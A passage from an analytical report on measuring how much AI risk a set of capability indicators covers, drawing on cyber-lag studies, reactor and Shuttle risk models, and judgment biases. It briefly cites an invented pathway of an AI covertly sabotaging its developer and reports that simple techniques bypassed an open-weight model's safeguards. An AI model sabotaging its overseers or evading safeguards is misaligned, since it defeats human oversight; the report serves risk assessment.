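Another substitute is an *open-weight model*, which anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer can't monitor how people use it or withdraw it after release. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on an index of general ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and it grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon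 Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures compare public models, so the gap to companies' private models may be larger.

In October 2026, Barry estimated that open-weight models were 6 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). That summer, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 months on narrow tasks and nearly 7 on long attacks against simulated networks. AISI considers the second figure weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. Barry's index differs from AISI's tests, so the two estimates don't show that the gap has widened since the summer.

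A model's overall lag is a poor guide to its lag in any one capability. By Raschka's measure, an earlier model, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind at its release, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the latest frontier models at hacking. Another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, lagged less at hacking than overall. The *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rated it level with a closed model six months older overall, but with one only four months older at hacking. None of these tests measures the lag for biological help, on which the largest pathway in the example depends.

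Anthropic's handling of Mythos shows how withholding a model can help defenders. In April 2026 the company gave an early version only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could also build complete exploits on its own. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, but there is other evidence that GLM-5.3 is useful to attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October study in which GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser at about $1,000 each.

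The lag puts a rough limit on what one company can achieve by withholding a capability. If an equally good open-weight model arrives after six months, withholding exploit writing prevents at most half a year of A's expected harm, a one-time reduction of $0.5 billion. With a lag of 93 days, the limit is about $0.25 billion. The actual benefit will be smaller if attackers have other tools in the meantime, unless defenders use the delay to make lasting repairs, as they did with Mythos.

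### Bottlenecks within an attack

A share of risk shows which pathways a capability affects but not which step of an attack holds attackers back. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) looked for these bottlenecks. They drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, and other incident data, to choose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing and malware.

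In a separate exercise, ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated the working days and direct expenses needed to repeat 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards without using AI. They assumed that a Google cyber expert of median skill would do the work. Rodriguez and colleagues called a stage a *bottleneck* if it took at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

| Stage | Attacks where it was a bottleneck, out of 13 | Average share of resources |
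|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (preparing the malicious tools) | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 7 | 19.2% |
| Actions on objectives (such as stealing data) | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploitation (using a flaw to get in) | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivery (getting the tools to the target) | 4 | 8.3% |
| Command and control (directing the tools remotely) | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installation (keeping a foothold) | 2 | 3.2% |

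This suggests putting indicators on weaponization and reconnaissance, which together take more than half of the resources. Rodriguez and colleagues found that existing tests focused heavily on exploitation but often neglected reconnaissance, avoiding detection and keeping a foothold. In their own tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 40% of attempts to avoid detection but only 6% of attempts at exploitation, so a test of exploitation alone would have missed what the model did best. They concluded that AI mainly gave attackers speed and scale. That conclusion was fair for a model from early 2025, but systems such as Mythos have since made it out of date.

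Each stage's share of an attack's cost also limits how much AI can save an attacker by helping with that stage alone. If AI made weaponization free, an average attack would cost 36% less, and the same budget would pay for 1.56 times as many attacks (1 ÷ 0.64). If AI halved the cost of every stage, the budget would pay for twice as many. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the blogger joshuasaxe181906 argues that most of the cybercrime economy has no single bottleneck, and that agents that help with many tasks could transform it. If so, a test of long autonomous operation would give better warning than a test of any one stage.

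The 10% rule also sets a low threshold. With seven stages, the average share is 14%, so an attack with evenly spread costs would have seven bottlenecks. But if the analysts divided weaponization into four equal parts, each would account for about 9% of the cost and none would count as a bottleneck, even though the attack hadn't changed.

Measuring cost can also fail to identify the stage that stops an attacker. A novice may be unable to complete a stage that takes an expert one day, however much time or money they spend, and attackers may usually fail at a low-cost stage. Murray and colleagues prefer to find bottlenecks from the probability of completing each step, partly because they think this would work better across different kinds of risk. That seems right for measuring coverage, because expected harm already depends on those probabilities. Neither method shows how much of the total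 risk comes from a given attack, so an analyst could find the best place for an indicator on a pathway that contributes little to the total.

### When a capability is necessary

The shares in the capability map are valid only if each pathway needs the capabilities listed for it. The analyst can test this by asking, for each capability, whether the harm could still happen if no AI had it.

Covert sabotage passes the test. In E, an AI system acts against its developer without the developer noticing in time. A human could sabotage the company instead, but that would be a different risk that exists whether or not AI can do the same. E can't happen without this capability, so its share stays at 20%.

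Exploit writing doesn't pass, because people can do it without AI. The 13 attacks that Google's experts studied include Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, and both happened long before AI could write such exploits. AI makes this work faster and cheaper, which allows more attacks. By the earlier figures, only $0.3 billion of A's $1.0 billion depends on exploit writing, so its share should be 6% instead of 20%.

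Coverage would still be 40% if A needed AI persuasion, because the analyst's imitation test would then cover all of A. But human con artists can trick employees too. Suppose attacks like A would still cost $0.5 billion a year if AI could neither write exploits nor persuade people. That half of A's cost comes from a bypass route, so coverage falls to 30% ($1.5 billion out of $5.0 billion).

Saving time can make an attack possible. In the Firefox study, GLM-5.3 worked from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet shipped to users. A person who needed several months to write the same exploit would finish after most users had installed the fix. Whether AI is necessary for that attack depends partly on how quickly the fix reaches users, which a test of the model can't measure.

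## How much risk lies on pathways nobody has listed

The $5.0 billion of expected harm in the invented example comes from five pathways that the analyst thought of. The risk on any other pathways is the *unlisted remainder*, and the larger it is, the lower the list's completeness (its share of the true total risk). An analyst can't add up the remainder pathway by pathway, because any pathway the analyst can name could go on the list. Most indirect ways to estimate the remainder work better for frequent harms than for catastrophes.

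### How reactor regulators treat gaps

Reactor engineers model risk with a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which combines event trees and fault trees. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) separates the uncertainties in such a model into three kinds. *Parameter uncertainty* is doubt about a number, such as how often a valve sticks. *Model uncertainty* arises when experts disagree about how to represent something, such as how a pump's seals behave after losing cooling. *Completeness uncertainty* comes from anything that contributes to the risk but is missing from the model. In the invented example, the dispute over the probability of C is parameter uncertainty, and the possibility of a sixth pathway is completeness uncertainty.

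Analysts already know about some gaps. A plant's owner may have no earthquake model, or analysts may leave out the effects of ageing because they have no agreed way to calculate them. They can then extend the model or show that the gap is too small to matter, for example with a *bounding analysis*, which assumes the worst credible outcome and the highest credible likelihood. Under one of Drouin and colleagues' criteria, analysts can drop an initiating event that happens less than once in 100 million years.

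Suppose the analyst in the example knows that the list omits attacks on satellites. The analyst is confident that such an attack has a yearly probability of at most 0.1% and would cost at most $20 billion. The expected harm is then at most $0.02 billion a year, or 0.4% of the listed total, so leaving it off is reasonable. But fifty omissions of that size could add up to $1.0 billion a year, as much as pathway A. Drouin and colleagues therefore want analysts to consider the combined risk of everything they leave out. Such bounds are also less reliable for AI than for pumps, because a new model can make an attack easier within months.

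Nobody can bound a gap they don't know about, so Drouin and colleagues leave unknown gaps to other methods, such as safety margins. They also include monitoring and corrective action among the ways to deal with incompleteness. The regulator's staff examine an application more closely as the calculated risk approaches the limit. These precautions make sense for someone deciding whether to approve a change to a plant, but they don't measure how complete the risk analysis is.

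### Subtracting the known risk from the total

Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, propose a way to calculate one. A system can fail from causes that the risk model includes or from causes that it doesn't. Let K be the probability of failure from known causes, U the probability of failure from unknown causes, and T the total. If known and unknown failures are independent, then

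T = K + U − K·U

where the last term avoids counting a failure twice when both kinds of cause occur. Solving for U gives

U = (T − K) / (1 − K)

and completeness is K / T.

In Everett and Dezfuli's illustration, K averages 0.1 and T averages 0.3, so U is 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22. Their simulation, which uses a range for each quantity, gives 0.23 for U. Completeness is one-third. When the probabilities are much smaller, as they are for most pathways in the example, K·U is negligible and U is almost exactly T − K. An analyst can subtract expected harm in dollars the same way.

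The analyst needs a belief about T that doesn't come from adding up the list. For rockets, it can come from past failure rates. Everett and Dezfuli point out that the failure rates of launch vehicles have historically levelled off at around 1 in 200, so a new design is unlikely to do better than 1 in 500. If a risk model gave 1 in 2,000 for a new rocket, the causes in the model would probably account for no more than a quarter of the risk.

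The same reasoning may work for frequent AI harms. Suppose banks recorded losses of $0.9 billion a year from automated mass fraud, and the methods on the analyst's list accounted for $0.6 billion of that. Unlisted methods would then account for the other $0.3 billion, and the list would be 67% complete for fraud. No such record exists for C (the engineered pathogen) or E (the AI system acting against its developer).

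An analyst could instead ask specialists for the total probability of an AI catastrophe and subtract the risk already on the list. But the specialists would probably imagine scenarios much like those listed, so the subtraction would mostly compare the list with itself. The result would also depend heavily on their answer. If they put the total expected harm at $7 billion, the list would be 71% complete, and if they put it at $50 billion, it would be 10% complete. If they said $4 billion, which is less than the list already contains, the remainder would be negative. Everett and Dezfuli treat a negative remainder as a sign of conflicting assumptions, so the subtraction is at least a useful check.

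They don't consider the need for a belief about the total, T, a serious constraint. They argue that someone without such a belief would have no grounds even to suspect that causes were missing. That doesn't follow, because an analyst with no idea of the total may still know that similar lists have usually turned out to be incomplete.

Everett and Dezfuli also recommend revising the belief about T after the analysis, since its results are evidence about the total. This requires a second belief, about completeness, which averages 0.3 in their illustration. With K at 0.1, that belief alone would imply a total of about 0.33. So an analyst who has no record from which to estimate the total ends up guessing completeness, which the method was supposed to provide.

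### What early estimates for the Space Shuttle missed

If we have to guess how complete a list of pathways is, the record of past risk models can inform the guess. NASA's Space Shuttle is an unusually well-documented case. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used the agency's risk model and 30 years of flights to calculate how risky the Shuttle had been at earlier points in the programme. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett) compared the results with earlier estimates.

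| Date of estimate | Basis | Chance of losing the crew on a flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Engineering judgment | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | Judgment with more use of data | About 1 in 35 |
| 1995 | Partial risk model | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | Partial risk model | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010 | Full risk models | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
| Looking back at the first flight | Full risk model with hindsight | 1 in 12 |

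If the retrospective figure is right, the 1982 estimate was roughly 80 to 800 times too low for the first flight, and the 1983 estimate was about three times too low. The estimates from 1995 onwards describe a Shuttle that NASA had already made safer, so they aren't directly comparable with the figure for the first flight.

Some of these errors came from poor methods rather than missing knowledge, so Benjamin and colleagues estimated what a detailed risk model would have shown at the time, without the lessons of the Shuttle's two fatal accidents. Just before the 25th flight, on which *Challenger* was lost, the actual risk was about five times what such a model would have predicted, so completeness was about 20%. Before the 87th flight, the actual risk was about three times the prediction, so completeness was about 33%.

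The retrospective figures are themselves estimates. If the risk had been 1 in 12 on each of the first 24 flights, the chance of completing all of them without losing a crew would have been about 12%. The 1 in 12 estimate may therefore be somewhat high, though this is far from proof.

Most of the gap also came from causes NASA already knew about. Before the accidents, engineers knew that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints could fail in the cold, and that foam from the external tank could damage the orbiter. They badly underestimated both dangers, partly because earlier flights had succeeded. Benjamin and colleagues call such risks "underappreciated" and group them with unknown ones. An analyst who measures coverage should keep the two separate, because correcting a pathway's weight is possible only if the pathway is on the list. The Shuttle figures of 20% and 33% therefore overstate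 how much of the risk came from unlisted causes.

Hamlin found that experience alone did not appreciably reduce the shuttle's risk over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with the main causes. The risk fell by about 40% with the redesign after *Challenger*. It then rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam, which unexpectedly led to more debris hitting the orbiter. The redesign after *Columbia* reduced it by about 35%. A list of AI pathways could similarly stay incomplete for years unless people investigate what goes wrong, and an apparently unrelated change could add to the risk.

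Williams, Ross and Nieberding argue in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems* that the usual risk models concentrate on hardware and tend to omit human causes. They reviewed more than fifty failures and other incidents involving rockets, spacecraft and other large systems, and found that human causes predominated. In 1999, for example, a Titan rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit because someone had entered a zero instead of a one in the flight software. Software checks missed the mistake, and launch staff who noticed something odd did not follow it up diligently.

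Their sample was not meant to be comprehensive, and they classified the causes by judgment. Still, a list of AI pathways that starts from what models can do could easily have the same bias. OpenAI's sycophantic update involved a human failure of this sort, since some testers had felt the model was off and the company launched it anyway.

### NASA's proposed margins

Benjamin and colleagues looked for similar gaps in rockets. Across 15 systems with at least five launches, 28% of the first five launches failed, compared with about 7% of all launches for the full set of 19 systems. They estimated that the initial risk was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, developed under extreme time pressure, and about three times for the American Atlas. For Delta, which used proven parts from an earlier rocket, the initial and known risks were about equal.

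Nuclear reactors had three accidents with melted cores in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one per 5,000 reactor-years. A major study in 1975 had predicted one per 20,000, a quarter of that rate. Two of the three accidents, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, involved causes that the study or other risk analyses of the time had left out. The comparison is loose because there were only three accidents, and because the prediction covered American reactors but the record is worldwide.

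Benjamin and colleagues use this evidence to suggest how much extra risk to assume before a system goes into operation. They express the extra risk as a multiple, r, of the known risk, so completeness is 1 / (1 + r).

| Type of system | Extra risk as a multiple of known risk | Implied completeness |
|---|---|---|
| At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with risk that has levelled off | 0 | 100% |
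| New, but with familiar technology, little time pressure and safety as the priority | About 1 | 50% |
| New, with more time pressure, but without the full combination of problems below | About 2 | 33% |
| New, with unfamiliar or tightly linked technology, significant time pressure, and cost or schedule at least as important as safety | About 4 | 20% |
| As above, but with extreme time pressure and safety well down the list | Up to 9 | 10% |

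Frontier AI involves new technology and intense competition, so it plausibly belongs in one of the last two rows. But the ratios come mostly from rockets, and Benjamin and colleagues intend them for systems with a full risk model whose results agree with experience of similar systems. A list of five AI pathways is not such a model, so its completeness could be even lower. It could also be higher, because the ratios include underappreciated risks, which may already be on the list. The table is most useful as a warning against assuming 90% completeness for a new technology without a good reason.

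Benjamin and colleagues use a ratio because they expect many safety measures to reduce known and unknown risks together. After the loss of *Columbia*, for example, NASA began photographing the Shuttle in orbit to look for damage from foam. The photographs could also reveal damage from tiny meteoroids.

Narrow measures don't have this effect. Suppose the five-pathway list is 70% complete, so the true total is $7.1 billion and the unlisted remainder is $2.1 billion. If narrow safeguards halved the harm on A, B and D, the listed total would fall from $5.0 billion to $4.0 billion, but the remainder would stay at $2.1 billion. The list's completeness would fall to 65%, even though the list was unchanged and total harm had fallen.

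### Comparing two independent lists

Two teams that list pathways separately can estimate how many they both missed. The method, called *capture–recapture*, comes from counting animals. Biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one team lists 20 pathways, another lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. (These figures are invented and separate from the five-pathway example.) The first team found 10 of the second team's 15 pathways, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the pathways that exist, its 20 are two-thirds of 30:

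estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the teams have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different pathways, which leaves 5 unlisted. The combined list is 83% complete by count.

The calculation assumes that a pathway on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. That assumption fails if both teams tend to miss the same pathways. If there were another 30 pathways that neither team would ever think of, perhaps because both consisted of cybersecurity specialists, the teams could still produce these two lists, and the estimate would still be 30. The true total would be 60, however, and the lists would contain 42% of it instead of 83%.

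Teams with different specialities can instead make the estimate too high. If a cybersecurity team and a biology team shared only 2 pathways, the estimate would be 150, but the overlap might be small only because they had looked in different places. The estimate also depends on which entries someone judges to be the same. If "voice-clone fraud" and "impersonation of executives" count as different pathways, the overlap shrinks and the estimated total grows.

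Even with a correct count of the missing pathways, we would know little about their risk. If one of the 5 missing pathways were as dangerous as C, it alone would add $2.0 billion of expected harm. Since the listed pathways account for $5.0 billion, completeness by risk would then be at most 71%.

### How far hazard-analysis teams overlap

Hospital studies give some idea of how well such teams perform. *Is failure mode and effect analysis reliable?* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2009) tested a method in which a team maps a process and lists the ways it could fail. Two teams separately studied how hospital staff use the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. According to *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012), each team listed about 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists. The teams also disagreed completely about which five failures were most important.

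The two teams each found 50, with 17 in common, so capture–recapture would put the total at about 147 (50 × 50 / 17). Together they found 83, or 56% of that total. The overlap may be artificially low, however, because one team divided the process into 8 steps and the other into 10.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, then compared the lists with 22 real incidents that staff had reported over three years. The teams had listed the type of failure involved in 13 of these incidents (59%). This figure is close to 56% partly by chance, because it is a share of incidents, while the 56% is a share of failure types. The teams missed the other 41%, but with only 22 incidents, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 23% to 61%.

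Of the nine incidents they missed, seven involved doses that staff never gave and two involved prescriptions for the wrong route into the body. Omitted doses were the most commonly reported failure in the hospitals' records, yet neither team had listed them. Capture–recapture can't detect this kind of shared blind spot. Perhaps people who go through a process step by step tend to look for mistakes in each step and don't consider that a step might be skipped.

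The missed incidents don't show how much harm the lists left out. Staff rated the incidents that matched the lists as causing minor harm or none, and the most dangerous failures might never have appeared in such a small sample. A reviewer from outside the teams pointed out other omissions, including failures to check for allergies. The researchers asked 56 professionals for comments and only three sent any, so a wider review might have found more omissions.

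In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) set out to compare two hazard analysis techniques in the same clinic, with each other and with risks identified retrospectively. That design would suit AI well, because two teams could list pathways by different methods and then check both lists against incidents that neither team had seen. A pathway that appeared in the incidents but on neither list would be direct evidence that both methods can miss the same pathway.

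High percentages in such studies need the same care as coverage figures. *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk-assessment methods for patient safety* includes a study whose team listed 102 risks and judged that 20 recommendations addressed about 75% of the total estimated risk, but that total included only the processes the team had considered.

### Estimating the chance of a new kind of incident

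Incident records can also give an estimate without competing lists. The *Good–Turing* method, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking, uses the number of incident types that have appeared exactly once.

Suppose an AI incident database contains 200 incidents, and 12 types of incident have appeared only once (again, the figures are invented). The estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new type is

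12 / 200 = 6%

To see why, we can set aside each incident in turn and check whether its type appears among the other 199. For 12 of the 200 incidents, it doesn't. Each of those 12, which make up 6% of the record, would have surprised someone who had seen only the other 199.

This estimate could be very useful for ordinary fraud. If it fell from 6% to 1% over several years, and incidents were sorted into types the same way throughout, the list would be getting close to complete for the kinds of fraud that people report. The sorting has to stay the same because dividing broad types into narrower ones creates more types with a single incident, which raises the estimate.

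The method fails for rare catastrophes because it measures new types' share of future incidents rather than their share of future harm. In the five-pathway example, suppose the record contains A, B and D but not C or E. The chance that the next event will be C or E is 1.3%, yet they account for 60% of the expected harm. Even a perfect estimate of the chance of a new type would therefore make the record look almost complete.

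Shared blind spots cause a different failure, because a slow harm that nobody recognises as an AI incident never enters the database and is missing from both the 12 and the 200. The Good–Turing estimate also depends on future incidents coming from the same mix as past ones, which is doubtful when a new model can make a type of attack practical for the first time. The 6% might therefore be much too low for next year, even if it is a reasonable estimate for next week.

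### When the analysis itself may be wrong

An analyst might leave a pathway off the list because a careful study found it almost impossible. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such a study provides less reassurance than its result suggests. A calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

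P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

where P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true.

Suppose a study estimates the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the study has a serious flaw and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance of the catastrophe. The probability that the study is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the study's estimate. Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the study is wrong.

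A flaw rate of one in a thousand is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones do. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction.

"Probing the Improbable" distinguishes errors in the theory, the model and the calculation. A model can be wrong because its list of relevant factors is incomplete. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test, who were experts and knew that the stakes were high, expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. It reached 15 because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

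Their main case is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. A safety analysis for an American collider put the risk of one such disaster below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing at least one error.

The collider had been running for five years when other researchers found a flaw in the analysis. It had treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such disasters are rare, but people could only observe a planet that had survived. The researchers corrected for this and put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year, so the analysis's reassuring conclusion held up.

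This shows why the formula is hard to apply. The chance that an argument is flawed can be estimated roughly from past errors, but there is usually little basis for estimating the chance of disaster if it is flawed. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that this second number is the hardest to estimate, so they ask how low it would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. For CERN's Large Hadron Collider, they suppose a limit of 1,000 expected deaths and a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they see no substantive argument that it is.

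Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, doubt about an analysis could lower the estimated risk as well as raise it, but point out that when an estimate is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme case, in which a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the same collider. Nobody can be that confident in the physics and the calculation behind the number.

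The argument matters much less for pathways with larger probabilities. Pathway C has an estimated yearly probability of 0.1%. If there were a one-in-a-thousand chance that this estimate was badly flawed, and the true probability in that case was 1%, the combined figure would be 0.1009%, a difference the analyst could ignore.

A pathway that the analyst has dismissed as too unlikely can still add to the risk, because the analysis may be flawed. Suppose a study gave a sixth pathway a yearly probability of one in a billion and damage of $50,000 billion. Its expected harm would be $50,000 a year, which is negligible beside the $5.0 billion for the listed pathways. If the study had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the disaster had a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance in that case, the expected harm would be about $50 million a year, or 1% of the listed total. If both chances were one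 in a hundred, it would be about $5.0 billion, as much as the whole list. The same problem affects the regulator's cut-off of once in 100 million years, because few analyses are reliable enough to support a number that small.

A second argument helps if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. A later study of black holes that the Large Hadron Collider might create gave several independent reasons for thinking them harmless. For example, even if the theory that they would evaporate were wrong, dangerous ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. For an AI pathway, evidence that a model lacks a skill is fairly independent of evidence that a physical obstacle would stop an attacker, while two benchmarks with similar questions are likely to share weaknesses.

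### What completeness does to the coverage figures

The analyst's indicators cover 40% of the listed risk, and detection-weighted coverage is 31%. If the indicators cover none of the unlisted risk, their coverage of the total risk is each figure multiplied by completeness, the share of the total risk that is listed. The table uses the invented example.

| Completeness | True total a year | Risk-weighted coverage | Detection-weighted coverage |
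|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5.0bn | 40% | 31% |
| 70% | $7.1bn | 28% | 22% |
| 50% | $10bn | 20% | 15% |
| 20% | $25bn | 8% | 6% |
| 10% | $50bn | 4% | 3% |

At 70% completeness, the indicators would give a timely alarm for $1.54 billion of the $7.1 billion in expected harm, or 22%. Seventy percent is a high estimate by the standards of NASA's margins, because it implies that the unlisted risk is only 0.43 times the known risk. Benjamin and colleagues suggest more than twice that ratio for even the least worrying kind of new system.

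Assuming that the indicators cover none of the remainder may understate coverage, because an unlisted pathway could still need a monitored capability. For example, a new kind of attack might depend on exploit writing, which the analyst already tests. To estimate roughly how often this happens, the analyst can look at pathways that joined the list after the indicators were in place. If the indicators already covered 3 of the last 10, the analyst might assume that they cover about 30% of the remainder too. At 70% completeness, risk-weighted coverage would then be 37% instead of 28%. However, the pathways that people think of late may differ from those that nobody has thought of, and ten cases is a small sample.

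## How well people judge what a list leaves out

An analyst without incident records or a second team's list has to estimate completeness by judgment. The analyst usually shows specialists the list and asks how much of the risk it leaves out. Psychologists have tested this kind of question on everyday and business problems and found that people usually greatly underestimate how much the list omits.

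### The car that won't start

The classic experiment comes from *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), and *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives its main figures. The three psychologists asked college students to divide 100 trips, each delayed because a car failed to start, among the causes on a diagram. The full diagram had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The instructions warned that the named branches probably didn't cover everything.

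Two more groups of students saw diagrams with three of the six branches missing. Cars still fail for those reasons, so the students should have counted those failures under "all other problems". The researchers calculated how much that category should have received by adding what the first group had given to it and to the missing branches. They later repeated the test with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience.

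| Group | People | Branches removed | "Other" should have received | "Other" received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 93 | None | | 7.8% |
| Students | 29 | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | 26 | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | 13 | None | | 6.0% |
| Mechanics | 16 | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Students gave most of the missing branches' share to the branches that remained. When the diagram left out the starting, ignition and mischief branches, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. In effect, the students who saw this shortened diagram judged it to be 86% complete, while the first group's answers implied it was 53% complete. For the other shortened diagram, the figures were 77% and 39%.

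Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, which seems a little harsh. The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", compared with 16% for students who saw the same diagram, although both groups were small. The mechanics still gave "other" only half the share it should have had.

The figures for what "other" should have received come from other people's guesses, not from the true rates of car trouble, and the full diagram may have had gaps too. But the two sets of answers conflict whatever the true rates are.

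In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also judged a failure to start, from any cause, to be less likely. An incomplete list can therefore lower people's estimates of both the total risk and the share outside the list. This is a problem for anyone who estimates the unlisted risk by subtracting the listed risk from the total.

The amount of detail under a branch made little difference to how troublesome people judged it to be, even when they saw only its name. But they attributed about 30% more failures to the same problems when those problems were presented as two branches instead of one.

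### Forgetting what is out of sight

Slovic and colleagues attribute the error to *availability*, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. People easily think of a dead battery when the list includes the word "battery", but the phrase "all other problems" brings few examples to mind.

What comes to mind also depends on what people hear about. Slovic and colleagues report that people judged accidents to kill about as many Americans as disease, though disease actually killed about 15 times as many. They also describe two newspapers that ran more than three times as many articles about accidents as about deaths from disease. The newspapers may have shaped readers' beliefs or catered to them, and the correlation can't show which.

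Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested availability against two other explanations. One was ambiguity. A corroded cable might count as a battery problem or as something else, so a person could remember it and still file it under a listed branch. The other was credibility, since people may reasonably assume that whoever drew the diagram included the main causes. They varied the apparent credibility of the diagram's source, and separately observed which causes people thought of and how they sorted them. They found that availability caused error broadly, that ambiguity added to it when the categories were unclear, and that credibility caused none of it.

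If misplaced trust in the list doesn't cause the error, a disclaimer that the list may be incomplete probably won't prevent it. The students had read such a disclaimer and still made the error.

In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (Ofir, 2000), people who knew more about the subject were more accurate than those who knew less, but even they didn't fully adjust for the omissions. They relied on the causes they recalled, while people who knew less relied on how easy it felt to recall them.

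### The pull towards equal shares

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest instead that people start by giving every listed category the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. A cause that is no longer listed separately therefore doesn't get a starting share of its own. Each category's starting share is one in seven when the list has seven categories, and one in four when it has four.

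One of their tests, which Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005) describe in *Experimental Business Research*, separates this from forgetting. People judged the chance that a school other than Wharton would top the next *Business Week* ranking of business schools. Describing the event as "Chicago or Harvard or Kellogg or Stanford or another school" reminded people of the candidates but didn't raise the probability they gave. The total rose when each of those schools had its own line to fill in.

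Fox and Clemen also tested people who study or practise decision analysis, the members of the Decision Analysis Society. They asked them to give probabilities for how many members the society would have in five years. For half of them, "more than 1,000" was one of five ranges on the form, and the median probability they gave it was 12%. For the rest, four of the five ranges were above 1,000, and the probabilities for those four added up to 27%. Both groups already knew that a number above 1,000 was possible, so forgetting that possibility doesn't explain the difference.

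The effect was bigger when people knew less. Business students judged the chance that a stock index would end the year at 4,000 or below, a range that made up either one or three of the four categories. For the Jakarta index, which the typical student knew nothing about, the median estimates were 25% and 75%, exactly what dividing the probability equally among the categories would give. For the more familiar NASDAQ, the medians were 25% and 50%.

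*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* sets out a model of this kind, in which a judged probability mixes a person's underlying belief with an equal share for each category. In simplified form,

judged probability = (1 − w) × belief + w × equal share

where w is the strength of the pull. Two different forms are enough to solve for both unknowns. The equal share for "more than 1,000 members" was 20% on one form and 80% on the other, so the 15-point gap between the answers is 0.6w. That makes w 0.25 and the underlying belief about 9%. The same sum gives a w of 0.5 for the NASDAQ and 1 for Jakarta. These are only rough figures, because they compare the medians of different people.

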